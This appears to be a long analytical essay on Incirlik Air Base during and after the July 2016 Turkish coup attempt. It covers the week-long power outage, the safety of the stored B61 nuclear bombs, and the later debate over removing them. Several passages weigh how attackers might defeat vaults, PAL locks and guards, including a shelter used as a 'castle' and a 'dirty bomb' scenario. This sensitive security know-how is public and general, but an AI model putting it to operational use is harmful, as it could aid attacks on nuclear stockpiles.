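In the first hours, an airman in charge of one of the logistics buildings found it "really hard to communicate", so he turned on his phone's hotspot. He immediately received messages from a colleague, who came in to look after the building's generator (Nieves Camacho, 2016, *39th LRS deployment and distribution flight provide total package*). By Monday, backup power was running the runway lights, air traffic control and the command systems, according to Defense Daily's *Power To Turkish Air Base Cut, U.S. Air Operations On Backup Generators*.

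The team that refuelled generators across the large base already worked full time fuelling aircraft for the war against ISIS. Rumbaugh (2016) reports in *39th LRS fuels mission* that the team switched to 24-hour operations on Monday morning. Diesel trucks drove from one generator to the next, each with a crew of two who swapped between driving and pumping every two hours. Their 12-hour shifts sometimes ran longer.

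One of the airmen told Rumbaugh that after two days of these rounds the team began to worry that the storage tanks were running low. The wing asked the Air Force's commands for Europe and the Middle East for help, and a C-5M, the largest American transport aircraft, flew in about 5,500 gallons (21,000 litres) in a bulk-delivery system, roughly what one road tanker carries. Rumbaugh does not date the flight, but if the worry began two days after Monday, the C-5M probably arrived on Wednesday 20 July or later. Other fuel came in large rubberised bladders. A photograph in Incirlik Air Base's *Incirlik Continues Operations* shows some of them in the fuel yard on 22 July, the day mains power returned, before airmen had emptied them into the tanks.

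European Command had said on Tuesday that there was enough fuel to carry out the mission. This was probably true, but only because the base had stopped powering everything. Deborah Lee James, the civilian head of the Air Force, said the following week that reserves had been too low to run the whole base. Published accounts do not give the size of the tanks or how much fuel the generators burned each day, so outsiders cannot work out how close the base came to running short.

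### Rationing and repairs

The wing kept the power on in buildings its missions depended on and left others without power. James said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Incirlik Ran Low on Reserves During Power Outage* that airmen slept on cots at work because those were the only places with air conditioning. Temperatures outside were above 90°F (32°C). The supermarket, which had a generator, put out chairs and power cords so people could charge their phones and cool down.

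Nobody had to ration food or water. The fitness centre closed for only a day and a half, then reopened with shorter hours. By Friday the troops still had showers and Wi-Fi, but Colonel Christopher Garver, the spokesman for the coalition fighting ISIS, said "things are starting to get uncomfortable", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Power Back at Incirlik, Life Returns to Normal*.

The base was short of people as well as power. It normally relied on contractors and on employees who lived outside the gates, and the Turkish lockdown kept many of them away. *Lights Out* (Rumbaugh, 2016) reports that airmen from the gym worked in the dining hall. The water and sewage plants were a more serious problem because they needed skilled staff. As soon as the power went out, the base's engineers asked for reinforcements, and more than 50 airmen came from other American bases in Europe to repair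 generators and help run the plants. One of them said he had about three days' notice (Sanders, 2016, *USAFE Airmen integrate, coordinate continuing 39th ABW missions*).

The communications squadron found a gap in the base's preparations for a long power cut, a foreseeable danger for a base near a war zone. Telephone and computer signals at Incirlik travel from a main building through relay stations to everyone else, so each station needs its own power. In *39th CS keeps comm channels open*, Rumbaugh (2016) reports that airmen checked the stations and found that a few had generator trouble and one had no generator. They located a small generator that could run that station and scheduled regular checks. Rumbaugh does not say which buildings the station served.

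### The guards and the vaults

The American security forces squadron manned every section around the clock and stayed on heightened alert all week. The heat was "just miserable", one sergeant said in *Day or night, 39th SFS shield Incirlik* (Nieves Camacho, 2016). In buildings with generators, 40 or 50 people at a time lay on the floor trying to cool off. One of the sergeant's colleagues was confident that the guards could have defeated any attacker, but he would be expected to say so in an Air Force article, and nobody tested the claim.

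Nothing public shows how the vaults' own power supply and alarms performed during the outage. The vaults presumably had backup power, since a power failure is an obvious risk at a nuclear storage site, but the Air Force has not described it in any of these accounts. The guards' alertness doesn't show whether the alarms failed, because extra guards would have been a sensible precaution in the week after a coup attempt either way.

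The Pentagon came closest to discussing the subject at a press conference that week, when Peter Cook said it had taken steps to strengthen security for "special weapons" at the base (McGarry, 2016, *Power Restored to Turkey Base Used for US Airstrikes against ISIS*). He gave no details and said Pentagon policy is not to discuss "strategic assets."

### Flying on generator power

Aircraft could fly from the base without power from the Turkish grid. When operations resumed on Sunday, a refuelling tanker and a Predator drone were the first to take off, Military Times reported. An Air Force spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Chris Karns, acknowledged only a "slight decrease" in missions against ISIS from Incirlik between 16 and 19 July. That may understate the drop, because the airspace closure had stopped all flights for about one of those four days. The closure also means that the power cut can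 account for only part of the drop.

Aircraft based elsewhere made up the difference. The A-10 attack jets normally based at Incirlik flew fewer hours, while F-16s, F-15Es and B-52 bombers flew more. The coalition flew extra tankers so jets from more distant bases could reach northern Syria and Iraq, as it had done before Turkey opened Incirlik to the campaign in 2015. Garver called the effect on the ground "exceedingly minimal". Officials would not say how many missions they had moved.

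The Pentagon was more concerned about a longer outage. Cook said on Monday that the lack of power was not yet limiting operations but could do so, and that a "protracted" outage might force the United States to make adjustments. By Tuesday the military was doing what officials called "prudent planning" to move its operations against ISIS out of Incirlik. They told CNN that this would mean relocating more than a dozen aircraft and dozens of people, possibly to Italy or Iraq. The military could bring in fuel for the generators, but continuing to do so at the existing pace of air strikes might become too expensive and cumbersome. The officials refused to comment on whether they were also planning to move the nuclear weapons.

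Those plans proved unnecessary when the power returned on Friday 22 July. European Command said it would keep the generators ready in case of another outage. Power Magazine's *Turmoil in Turkey Cuts Power to U.S. Military Base* used the outage to argue that overseas bases should have their own solar power and local grids, which would let them hold out longer than deliveries of liquid fuel would allow. It acknowledged that cost and the size and weight of batteries had so far prevented this.

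### What still came from Turkey

The garrison endured the outage and, by most accounts, could have continued for some time. But it relied on a good deal of outside help, nearly all of which had to cross Turkish territory. The C-5M could deliver its fuel only because Turkey had reopened the airspace. Other aircraft brought generators, spare equipment and ration packs, and they also needed Turkey's permission.

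A local Turkish supplier delivered more than 100 pallets of bottled water to the supermarket in three days, Brink reports, so the lockdown at the gates cannot have been total. But the outage had broken the normal supply chain for other goods, according to a caption in Incirlik Air Base's *Incirlik continues operations*, and about ten trucks of cargo arrived at once shortly after the power came back.

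If Turkey had closed the airspace and the roads for all six days, the Americans would have had only what was already in their tanks and storerooms, and the fuels team was worried about the tanks after two days of round-the-clock work. Incirlik shows that an American garrison could manage for most of a week without Turkish electricity while its aircraft could still land, but not how long the base could have lasted under a full blockade.

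## The case that the bombs were never in danger

On 18 July 2016 Peter Cook, the Pentagon press secretary, told reporters that the Pentagon had taken prudent steps to keep its people, facilities and weapons "in the safest place possible" (Washington Examiner, *After Turkey coup, Pentagon says nukes are safe*). A month later Deborah Lee James, the Air Force secretary, referred directly to the nuclear weapons, telling journalists in New York that they were "safe and secure" (Daily Sabah, 2016).

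These assurances prove little by themselves, because the Pentagon would probably have given them even if the bombs had been in danger. Kristensen wrote for the Federation of American Scientists in 2019 that officials had resisted calls to withdraw the weapons by saying the situation "wasn't as bad as it looked", though he had also heard of several internal reviews since the coup attempt.

Better support comes from people who doubted that the bombs should be in Turkey but did not think anyone was about to steal them. The Washington Examiner reported that non-proliferation experts agreed the weapons were in no danger of falling into the wrong hands. Christenson (2016), in *In wake of Turkish coup attempt, concerns rise over tactical nukes*, interviewed Eugene Habiger, a retired general who commanded US strategic nuclear forces in the 1990s. Habiger saw no military use for the bombs but thought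 the risk of losing them was remote.

Amy Woolf of the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, made the most careful statement of this view. She wrote that one can imagine a scenario in which the weapons might be at risk, but that its probability of success is "extremely low". A thief would have to get past the guards, open a vault, remove a heavy bomb and then defeat its lock, with American forces trying to kill him for most of that time.

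### The vault, the bomb's weight and the guards

Air forces used to keep nuclear bombs together in a storage area far from the aircraft. The WS3 vault replaced that arrangement at NATO's bases. *The Weapons Storage and Security System (WS3)* (Evans and Naventi, 1992) describes spreading the weapons among individual hardened vaults close to the aircraft that would carry them. American engineers designed the system in the 1980s, and Incirlik got its 25 vaults in 1998.

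Each vault is sunk into the concrete floor of an aircraft shelter. The bombs are on a rack that rises out of the ground, so nobody can walk into the vault to reach them. Cheryl Rofer (2016), in *Are Nuclear Weapons Stored in Turkey Under Threat?*, thinks the controls probably require keys or codes. She worked for 35 years at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, but had no special knowledge of Incirlik and assumed that its security resembled what she knew from elsewhere.

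Because the bombs are spread across 21 shelters, a group that forced its way into one would reach only a small part of the stock. But the guards have to watch all 21 shelters instead of one compound, which is one reason the double fence and its sensors matter. An alarm at the fence warns the guards before an intruder reaches any shelter.

The bombs are also hard to carry. Woolf points out that even someone who had opened a vault would struggle to move a B61 without the proper equipment. Rofer thinks it would take two or three people, or a trolley.

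American guards protected the weapons from behind the fence. In the Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America's nuclear weapons got tangled up* (2016), Kristensen estimated that about 130 members of the American security squadron had no other duty. They had attack dogs and protected a zone about a mile long and a quarter of a mile wide. The United States had some 3,000 military personnel in Turkey, most of them at Incirlik, and the guards could have called on others at the base for help.

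American policy leaves the guards little discretion. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, requires forces to deny unauthorised people access to the weapons. If that fails, they must take "any and all actions necessary" to regain control immediately, which includes killing the intruders.

The department also has rules to guard against traitors. It screens everyone who works with the weapons by reviewing their background and their medical and personnel records, and it keeps checking them afterwards. At least two qualified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a bomb, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

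These rules bear on the arrest of General Van, which alarmed people most in July 2016. Woolf mentions speculation that a determined attacker could reach the vaults "with inside assistance", but Van was an insider only at the outer fence. Nothing published suggests that he had the vault controls, the bomb codes or any authority over the American guards.

### The lock inside the bomb

Anyone who seized a bomb would still need the code for its permissive action link (PAL). Without the code, neither the American squadron guarding the bomb nor anyone who took it from them could set it off, even if they held it for years.

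The PAL is one of several features that the American military groups as "use control". The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, names two others that American warheads usually have. Command disablement lets custodians disable critical parts of the weapon. Active protection systems may detect tampering and disable the warhead on their own. The Los Angeles Times adds that sensors prevent the bombs from arming unless the sensors register the altitude and speed expected in flight.

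Command disablement, which lets troops make their own bombs unusable, strengthens the case considerably, though commentators in 2016 hardly mentioned it. If the bombs at Incirlik had this feature, an American garrison about to be overrun could have disabled them first and would not have had to hold out until help came. Whether the Americans prepared to do this is not public.

The firmest claims about the bombs' safety rest on these locks. Wesley Clark, who was NATO's supreme commander in the late 1990s, told the Los Angeles Times that the bombs were "very secure" and that "if you captured them, it would be like having a block of concrete". Kori Schake, a fellow at the Hoover Institution, went further in a written debate in *The New York Times*. According to The Times of Israel's *US nukes at Turkey base at risk of seizure*, she argued that the need for codes made the weapons "impossible to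 set off without authorization", so their presence in Turkey did not make them vulnerable to "capture and use", even if Turkey turned hostile to the United States.

### Who would have wanted them?

The physical barriers matter less if nobody had a reason to try to breach them, and in July 2016 the people who commanded armed men near Incirlik had other priorities.

The plotters were trying to take over a government in one night. They needed Ankara, the broadcasters, the general staff and ideally General Akar's signature on their proclamation. All they needed from Incirlik was fuel for their F-16s, and they got it. Attacking the vaults would have used up soldiers they were short of and started a battle with the United States. Even if they had captured the bombs, they could not have armed them or threatened to drop them on the country they hoped to govern.

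The government clearly wanted to arrest Van and his officers that weekend, and it did so without a fight. Master Sergeant Goode's recollection that the Turkish police never searched American facilities fits that aim well. Even ministers who blamed Washington for the coup had nothing to gain by shooting at American troops while part of their own army was in revolt.

James later said that relations with the Turkish troops on the base had been no problem during the coup attempt, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Her source was the American commander at Incirlik. Her statement is slightly odd, given that the base's Turkish commander was refuelling the rebels, but it supports the main point that the mutiny there was not directed at the Americans.

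ISIS is the exception, since it would have wanted a nuclear weapon and, according to the Los Angeles Times, held territory a little more than 100 miles (160 kilometres) from the base. But it had no force at the base, and a raiding party would have faced the full American garrison whether or not there was a coup. The danger was that ISIS might exploit the confusion, but the coup attempt was over within a day.

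For the weekend of 15 July, the argument from motive is very strong, probably stronger than the argument from locks and vaults. It is also more fragile, because motives can change quickly and a vault works the same way whoever is outside it. Nobody had predicted in June that the commander of Incirlik would help bomb the Turkish parliament in July.

### Barriers that buy time

Woolf writes that the safety, storage and use-control features are "designed to delay" intruders while security forces defeat them and restore control. The features are therefore not meant to keep a bomb safe indefinitely, a qualification that Clark and Schake leave out.

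The Pentagon's documents support her view. Its handbook organises nuclear security around five tasks: deter, detect, delay, deny and defeat. It defines delay as prolonging the time an adversary needs to get access, to give guards longer to engage and defeat him. Vault designers also seem to think in terms of delay. The War Zone's *U.S. Building Container Vaults To Deploy U.S. Nuclear Bombs To Remote Bases* reports that when Sandia National Laboratories recently developed a portable vault for B61s, its team left a fixed delay time out of the requirements to save time, and noted that this was a departure from usual practice.

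The barriers succeed if they delay an intruder for longer than defenders need to arrive and win. At a base in Montana or Missouri, the defenders include the guards, the rest of the base, the local police and eventually the whole US military. With all these forces answering to one country's authorities, the response is very unlikely to fail.

At Incirlik only the first defenders were American. The guards inside the fence could reach any shelter within minutes, and they would almost certainly have been enough against a small group of intruders. After them, the nearest help was the Turkish military, whose local commander was a rebel until Saturday morning. Help from other American bases had to come by air, and Turkey closed the airspace for about 24 hours. The Pentagon might have forced its way in, but it would presumably have tried to ask Turkey first, which was also difficult. Sisk reports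 in *Dependents and Possibly Nukes Staying Put in Turkey* (2016) that by Monday afternoon the American defence secretary, Ashton Carter, had still not spoken to his Turkish counterpart.

Cook more or less acknowledged the dependence on Turkey. He said he was confident about security because of American measures and "the support we're receiving from the Turkish government" (Cronk, 2016, *US personnel in Turkey safe, Pentagon spokesman says*). He was talking about the safety of Americans in general, not about the bombs, but the same government controlled the routes that any reinforcements for the guards would have used.

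In *Nukes In Turkey Raise Concerns About Weapons Throughout Europe*, security experts told the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, that attackers who got inside a hardened shelter might use it as a fortified "castle" to hold off the guards while they worked on the bombs. The group also recalled that in 2010 peace activists climbed the fence of Kleine Brogel, the Belgian base, and wandered for about an hour near buildings with nuclear vaults before a soldier with an unloaded rifle stopped them.

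The Kleine Brogel incident is embarrassing, but it is weak evidence about Incirlik. The activists never tried to open a vault, and Rofer says that such demonstrators have never come close to the weapons. Incirlik also had a much larger American force and a new fence. The castle argument is harder to dismiss, because it applies to any strong shelter. But it assumes that the attackers have already reached the door before the guards, and that they can make use of the time they gain.

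### Schlosser and the time it takes to beat a lock

The first widely read warning, Eric Schlosser's *The H-Bombs in Turkey*, addressed how much an attacker could do with that time. Schlosser, who had written a book about nuclear accidents, published it in *The New Yorker* on 17 July, two days after the coup attempt began. *Turkey Wrap* (Young 2016), a round-up for the Union of Concerned Scientists, singles out its central question of how secure the bombs at Incirlik were. Schlosser answered that the coded switches only delay unauthorised use, because someone with the right training can get round them. Consortium News' *Turkey's Nukes* quotes him as speaking of "a few hours".

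Rofer's article, published three days later, gave a very different estimate. She thought that plotters who were being hunted and had no special knowledge would be unlikely to defeat the PAL at all. If they somehow got a bomb off the base, they might defeat its PAL "within weeks or months", but determined, well-equipped people would be pursuing them the whole time.

If the lock on a bomb at Incirlik would hold for months, the United States would have plenty of time to find the bomb after a theft, but if it would hold only for hours, the guards would have to prevent the theft. Outsiders cannot say which figure is nearer the truth, because the answer depends on classified details and on who is trying to defeat the lock. Schlosser assumed an attacker with the right training and Rofer assumed one without it, which explains part of the gap between their estimates.

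The evidence favours Schlosser on the narrower question of whether the lock is absolute. The Pentagon's 1996 manual describes use control as measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorised use, and it describes PALs in particular as delaying it. Robert Peurifoy, a retired Sandia engineer who designed the first use controls for American weapons in Europe, told the Los Angeles Times that the controls might only slow a terrorist down. "Either you keep custody or you should expect a mushroom cloud", he said. He thought it might not happen overnight but would not take long.

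Peurifoy's prediction is also too confident, because it ignores everyone who would be looking for the bomb. But he knew the early devices better than almost anyone, and his warning and the manual together make Schake's "impossible" and Clark's comparison to a block of concrete hard to defend as general statements. Both are fair descriptions of a bomb that has been missing for an afternoon, but not of one that has spent a year in a well-equipped laboratory.

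Rofer's conclusion that the coup attempt posed "not much" danger to the weapons holds even if Schlosser's figure is right, because nobody seized a bomb. It depends on the American guards having kept control of the fence, which they did.

### Lewis on the base, Stimson on a longer war

Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, worried about Incirlik itself. *America's Nukes Aren't Safe in Turkey Anymore* (Lewis, 2016) describes an incident that April in which two members of a local right-wing group tried to pull a sack over an American airman's head on the base, about one kilometre from the perimeter around the weapons. They wanted revenge for a perceived slight to Turkish soldiers.

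The two men with a sack were no threat to the nuclear vaults, which were still a kilometre and a double fence away. But the incident does show that hostile people could get through the outer gates, or were already inside them, months before the coup attempt. That affects whether guards could respond before attackers got through the barriers, because a plan that relies on early warning at the edge of the base loses time if the attackers are allowed to be there. Lewis's larger complaint was that Incirlik had become a "glorified storage depot" with no aircraft to use the bombs, so there was no good reason to accept even a small risk. Someone can accept that argument for moving the bombs and still believe they were perfectly safe that weekend. Rofer did roughly that, calling his case for removal compelling in the same article in which she played down the danger.

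The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, published the objection that the Pentagon's defenders have found hardest to answer a month after the coup attempt. *B61 Life Extension Program* (Blechman and Heeley, 2016) is mainly about the cost of modernising the bombs and gives Incirlik only a paragraph. Blechman and Heeley wrote that whether the United States could have kept control of the weapons in a "protracted civil conflict" was "an unanswerable question".

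They argue that July 2016 was a lenient test. The coup collapsed in a day, and the government that soon regained control of the base wanted the Americans to stay. In a war lasting months, Incirlik might have changed hands several times, and the flights that replenished its fuel in July could have stopped. Connolly (2016), writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, another Washington group, also wrote that the facilities at Incirlik are not designed to withstand a siege.

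Woolf argues that anyone who took a bomb would have to get past its lock while American and NATO forces used every means, including deadly force, to recover it. That would still be true in a civil war. Clark told the Los Angeles Times that the United States could remove the bombs quickly if the situation deteriorated. One could also argue that a long conflict, unlike a coup, gives some warning, and that each Turkish faction would have had good reason to seek American support and little reason to attack American troops.

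Clark's reply is the weakest of these, because on the first night and the next day, when moving the bombs seemed most urgent, the United States would have needed the consent of whoever held the runway. An early evacuation would have avoided this problem, but Washington would have had to risk insulting an ally by acting on a warning that might well have looked like a false alarm.

The argument about factions is better, though it speculates about factions that never formed. So Blechman and Heeley were right that nobody can answer their question with confidence. Their evidence gives less support to their claim of "serious risks" that terrorists or other hostile forces would seize the weapons, because uncertainty about the answer doesn't show that a seizure was likely. Laicie Heeley was more careful when she spoke to reporters. She told Agence France-Presse that there were significant safeguards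 but that they "don't eliminate risk". She told DW, in *Removing nukes from Turkey* (2016), that the bombs' military value was too small to justify whatever risk remained.

Mark Fitzpatrick, who headed the Washington office of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, concluded afterward that there was more reason to worry about the weapons that weekend than during earlier Turkish coups. Roth's *Nuclear Security in Turkey* prints his remark directly after Woolf's assessment. The two are compatible, because the probability could have risen and still been extremely low.

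### Three ways to lose a bomb

People on both sides often misunderstood each other because they used "safe" without distinguishing three dangers. Somebody might obtain a working bomb, obtain the nuclear material inside one, or gain control of a bomb that they cannot use but that the United States badly wants back.

The argument that the bombs were safe is strongest when the concern is someone obtaining a working bomb. An attacker would have to overcome every barrier, including the PAL, and would also need an aircraft or a way around the sensors. A small group could not plausibly have done this in July 2016. Turkey itself would have had a better chance than any terrorist, since a government can give its scientists a laboratory and as much time as they need. Rofer wrote that she could not fully address the possibility of loyal Turkish forces overrunning the storage area, partly because the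 relevant information is classified and partly because she did not know Incirlik well enough. A NATO government was very unlikely to attempt this. Still, her reassurance is about thieves, and readers have often taken it to cover the Turkish state too.

A thief without the code to detonate a bomb could still take it apart for its nuclear material. Connolly points out that a bomb disabled by its lock is still valuable, since people with the right technology and expertise could reuse what is inside. She thought this would be difficult but possible. Rofer doubted that anyone on the run would have the time. The protection against this danger comes from the vault, the guards and the search that would follow a theft. Clark's comparison with concrete doesn't hold here, because concrete contains nothing dangerous for a thief to extract.

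An attacker could also blow up a bomb where it was stored. The Project On Government Oversight warned that someone who broke into a storage site would need very little time to make a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. This would be a serious local disaster and a political catastrophe for NATO, but it would almost certainly not be a nuclear explosion. American designers must ensure that if a weapon's own explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT is no more than one in a million. Delay helps least in this scenario because the attackers don't have to remove anything or escape, so security depends on stopping them before they reach a bomb.

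The PAL gives hardly any protection against someone who only wants to hold a locked bomb. Schake denied that the weapons were vulnerable to "capture and use", but a bomb can be captured without being used. A faction that surrounded the shelters could not have destroyed a city, but it could have asked Washington for recognition, for money or for Gülen to be handed over, and no American president could have treated fifty nuclear bombs in hostile hands as worthless. Disabling the bombs first would have reduced their value to a captor but not eliminated it, because the nuclear material would still have been there.

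The Turkish government could have controlled when, or whether, the bombs left Incirlik by keeping the runway closed. It would not have needed to break into the vaults, and American guards could still have held the inner fence with every bomb locked and accounted for.

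## The case that the bombs had become hostages and should leave

The United States could retrieve its bombs from Turkey only with the Turkish government's cooperation, and critics argued that retrieval would get harder the longer it waited. Someone could want them all removed for this reason even while accepting that nobody was about to steal one.

Kristensen made an early version of the argument in July 2016. In The Irish Times' *Turkey coup attempt raises fears over safety of US nuclear stockpile*, he said that keeping the bombs in Turkey had minimal benefits and that the risks had grown significantly over five years. "You only get so many warnings before something goes terribly wrong", he added. He told the Los Angeles Times that the bombs had been surplus to Europe's needs for two decades. Physical attack was always part of his worry, but his remark about warnings was also about timing,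 because a government that ignores one warning may be unable to act after the next.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Let's Get Our Nuclear Weapons Out of Turkey*, Steve Andreasen, who had worked on arms control at the White House in the 1990s, treats the coup attempt as a warning like the one the United States received in Iran in February 1979. Militants overran the American embassy in Tehran that month, and the United States regained control of it within hours. President Carter's administration considered closing the embassy but kept it open. That October Carter let the exiled shah into the United States, and days later Iranians seized the embassy again, demanded the shah's return and held Americans hostage for 444 days. Andreasen sees Gülen in the place of the shah, and asks what would have happened if the Turkish base commander had ordered his troops to turn their guns on the American guards.

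The comparison is loose, because Iran's new rulers were hostile to Washington while Turkey's government wanted the Americans to stay at Incirlik, and a nuclear storage area is far better defended than an embassy. But Andreasen's question about the commander was reasonable, since General Van had just spent a night working for the rebels. Andreasen also thought the bombs had virtually no military use, so even a small risk of a second warning was enough reason to leave after the first.

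Others with experience of NATO agreed. Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, called such weapons more of a security risk than an asset to the alliance, in a remark that the Nuclear Threat Initiative reprinted that July (NTI, 2016). A year later, Proto Thema's *Concerns raised over military presence, nukes stored in Turkey* (2017) quoted a former senior NATO official who wanted any bombs in Turkey removed. It also quoted a critic who asked why a base too dangerous for military families was safe enough for 50 hydrogen bombs. This argument is weak because the bombs, unlike the families, were in vaults behind a double fence.

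### "Essentially Erdogan's hostages"

People began calling the bombs "hostages" in October 2019. After President Trump and Erdoğan spoke by phone on 6 October, Turkey sent troops into northern Syria to attack Kurdish forces that had fought ISIS alongside the Americans. On 11 October Turkish artillery shells landed within a few hundred feet of an American outpost near the border.

Sanger (2019) reported in *The New York Times* that State and Energy Department officials had spent the following weekend reviewing plans to evacuate the roughly 50 bombs at Incirlik. One senior official said the weapons "were now essentially Erdogan's hostages". Sanger wrote that flying them out would "mark the de facto end of the Turkish-American alliance", while keeping them there would prolong a danger that Washington should have eliminated years earlier.

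Sanger attributes only the remark about hostages to the official. The two sentences that explain it have no attribution, and the newspaper labelled the article news analysis, so the dilemma may have come from the official or from Sanger. Later reports, such as Military Times' *With Turkey's invasion of Syria, concerns mount over nukes at Incirlik* (2019), attribute all of it to the official.

The explanation is also political. It claims that removing the bombs would wreck the alliance, not that Turkey would stop them from leaving. Jeffrey Lewis, who had called for their removal in 2016, told Snopes for *Is Turkey Holding 50 US Nuclear Weapons 'Hostage'?* (2019) that the United States "could take them out tomorrow". He said some people opposed this because the bombs could never go back. He also doubted that removal would end relations between the two countries, so on his account the bombs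 stayed mostly because of Washington's own reluctance.

Snopes went further and concluded that the United States could move the weapons out "at will". That is wrong, or at least incomplete, because the United States had custody of the bombs but did not control the runway. The Conversation's *Why the US has nuclear weapons in Turkey* points out that the Turkish government would have to help with a removal, or at least not obstruct it. Lewis's "tomorrow" also depends on the Turkish government letting the aircraft land.

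If the bombs were hostages, Washington should have made concessions to Turkey because of them, but it is hard to find any. In 2016 the United States refused to hand over Gülen without a legal case. In the summer of 2019 it suspended Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme for buying a Russian air defence system. Trump signed an order authorising sanctions on Turkish officials the day after the weekend review. Nothing published shows Turkey using the bombs as a threat in any of these disputes. Their presence may have deterred harsher American measures that nobody outside government knows about. On the public record, though, Washington was much more limited in what it could do with the bombs than in what it could do to Turkey.

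### Reviews without a removal

The 2019 review was one of several. The Conversation reports that the Defense and Energy Departments began planning to remove the bombs after the coup attempt. A *Guardian* article archived by News Sniffer says that officials had often considered such plans but never carried them out.

The United States did not remove the bombs in 2019 either. *Concern Grows About U.S. Weapons in Turkey* (Reif, 2019) reports that Victoria Coates, a White House official, knew of "no plans for that at the moment". An Air Force spokeswoman told Military Times that daily operations at the base had not changed. Senators Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced a sanctions bill that would have required the administration to assess other locations for the American "personnel and assets" at Incirlik. Fourteen other senators, seven from each party, co-sponsored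 it.

When asked on 16 October whether the weapons were safe, Trump said he was confident they were, which nearly confirmed that they existed. The Conversation argues that this made the bombs harder to remove. As long as neither government acknowledged them, the two could have quietly agreed to take them away. Once Trump had discussed them in public, removing them would look like a judgment on Turkey.

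Kristensen, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, thought Washington had "painted itself into a corner" by waiting. He believed it could have withdrawn the bombs in a calmer year without appearing to abandon an ally. He asked those who still thought Incirlik was a suitable place whether the Pentagon would approve a request to send American nuclear weapons to Turkey if none were there. He doubted it would. The question is useful because it sets habit aside, but it also leaves out the harm that removing weapons already there could do, which defenders of the deployment consider the main issue.

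### What it takes to move the bombs

Each bomb weighs about 700 pounds (320 kilograms), so a transport aircraft can easily carry one. The rest of the removal is harder, and The War Zone's *U.S. Reviewing Options For Pulling Nuclear Bombs Out Of Turkey* (2019) describes much of it.

First, the specially certified squadron in Washington state has to send C-17s with vetted crews. The same squadron flies planned nuclear transports and emergency evacuations. According to The War Zone, suitably equipped C-130s or C-5s could also carry the bombs if necessary, although Kristensen's team lists only the C-17. One aircraft would be very unlikely to take all 50 bombs, for safety and security reasons.

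The aircraft then need permission to cross Turkish airspace and land. Technicians take the bombs out of the vaults, and an armoured convoy drives them through the inner fence to an aircraft parked just outside. Air Force rules forbid other aircraft to fly directly over the loading in airspace the base controls, so at Incirlik the Americans would have to coordinate with Turkish officials even after the C-17 had landed. Other rules restrict the route and in-flight refuelling, and planners have to find secure airfields along the way for emergencies. Moving the bombs by road or sea would avoid the runway, but it would expose them to attack on the way and still require Turkey's consent.

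Satellites appear to have photographed the loading stage in December 2017 and again on 22 March 2019. Kristensen published two images from 2017, taken moments apart during one satellite pass. In the first, a column of armoured vehicles, including a truck towing what may be a weapons trailer, approaches the outer gate of the nuclear area. In the second, the column has passed through the gate and the trailer is turning towards the back of a C-17 with its ramp open. The 2019 image shows a similar scene, with a C-17 outside the gate, armed guards around it and an 18-metre truck lined up with the loading area.

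Kristensen said each scene could be either a real movement or a drill. A nuclear security inspection in 2017 reportedly included practice evacuations, so a drill is the likelier explanation for the scene that December. The images cannot show whether the trailer held live bombs, training dummies or nothing. But real movements did take place in these years. The War Zone's sources said that since 2011 the Air Force had flown limited numbers of bombs in and out of Turkey for maintenance and upgrades. Turkey evidently tolerated this, so a few flights at a time would not have ended the alliance.

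The last requirement is somewhere to put the bombs. Kristensen counted 96 empty places in active vaults in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, nearly twice what the 50 bombs would need. Lakenheath, a base in England, had 25 inactive vaults with room for another 100. He did not expect anyone to use this space, because voters and parliaments in those countries would probably object to receiving more nuclear weapons. Connolly had mentioned the same obstacle in 2016. Kristensen thought the bombs would more likely go back to the United States if Washington ever ordered an evacuation.

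### Whether they could have left in July 2016

The United States almost certainly could not have flown the bombs out during the first day and a half of the crisis, unless it was prepared to force its way in. The squadron certified to carry them is based roughly 10,000 kilometres from Incirlik, a flight of at least 12 hours. Even if Washington had given the order when the first tanks appeared on Friday evening, a C-17 from there could not have arrived before Saturday, the day Turkey closed its airspace. An aircraft already in Europe might have arrived on Friday night, but it would have needed to use a runway that General Van controlled.

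Removal became physically possible on Sunday 17 July, when Turkey reopened the airspace. A C-5M full of fuel landed later that week, so a C-17 could have landed too. But Turkey might not have agreed to a nuclear evacuation. One of its ministers was publicly accusing Washington of organising the coup, and C-17s collecting the bombs would have looked like preparation for a break with Turkey or something worse. Nothing published shows that the Americans asked.

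There was also a good reason not to move the bombs that week. *Dependents and Possibly Nukes Staying Put in Turkey* reports that Incirlik had been at Force Protection Level Delta, the highest American alert level, since the coup attempt. The military uses this level after a nearby terrorist attack or when intelligence suggests that one is imminent. A bomb is better protected in its vault than on a trailer, and the guards that week had too little sleep and air conditioning. Leaving the bombs underground was probably the right decision on 17 July, even if they should have been removed years before. This supports Kristensen's argument about timing, because Washington would most have wanted the bombs elsewhere during one of the worst weeks to move them.

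If the runway had stayed closed and the base had begun to fall, the Americans could have tried to disable or destroy the bombs, but that would not have brought them home. The War Zone describes a mechanism in the B61 that is triggered by entering a code, which activates a battery that overheats and burns out the bomb's electronics. The bomb then supposedly needs a complete overhaul at a depot, although some people think a determined state could repair it. The Conversation adds that troops could set off a bomb's chemical explosive without causing a nuclear explosion. As a last resort, the United States could have bombed its own vaults, but The War Zone doubted that enough aircraft with the right weapons were standing ready to hit all 21.

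### Reports that the bombs had gone

Rumours that the bombs had left Turkey have circulated repeatedly since the coup attempt. Kristensen called one version, that they had been moved to Romania, "some really bad disinformation", and none of the European vaults his team describes is in Romania. The rumours have lasted longer than they should have, partly because respectable sources repeat them with a caveat. NTI's country page on Turkey still lists "unconfirmed reports" that the warheads left after the coup attempt, directly below an estimate that 20 are in Turkey.

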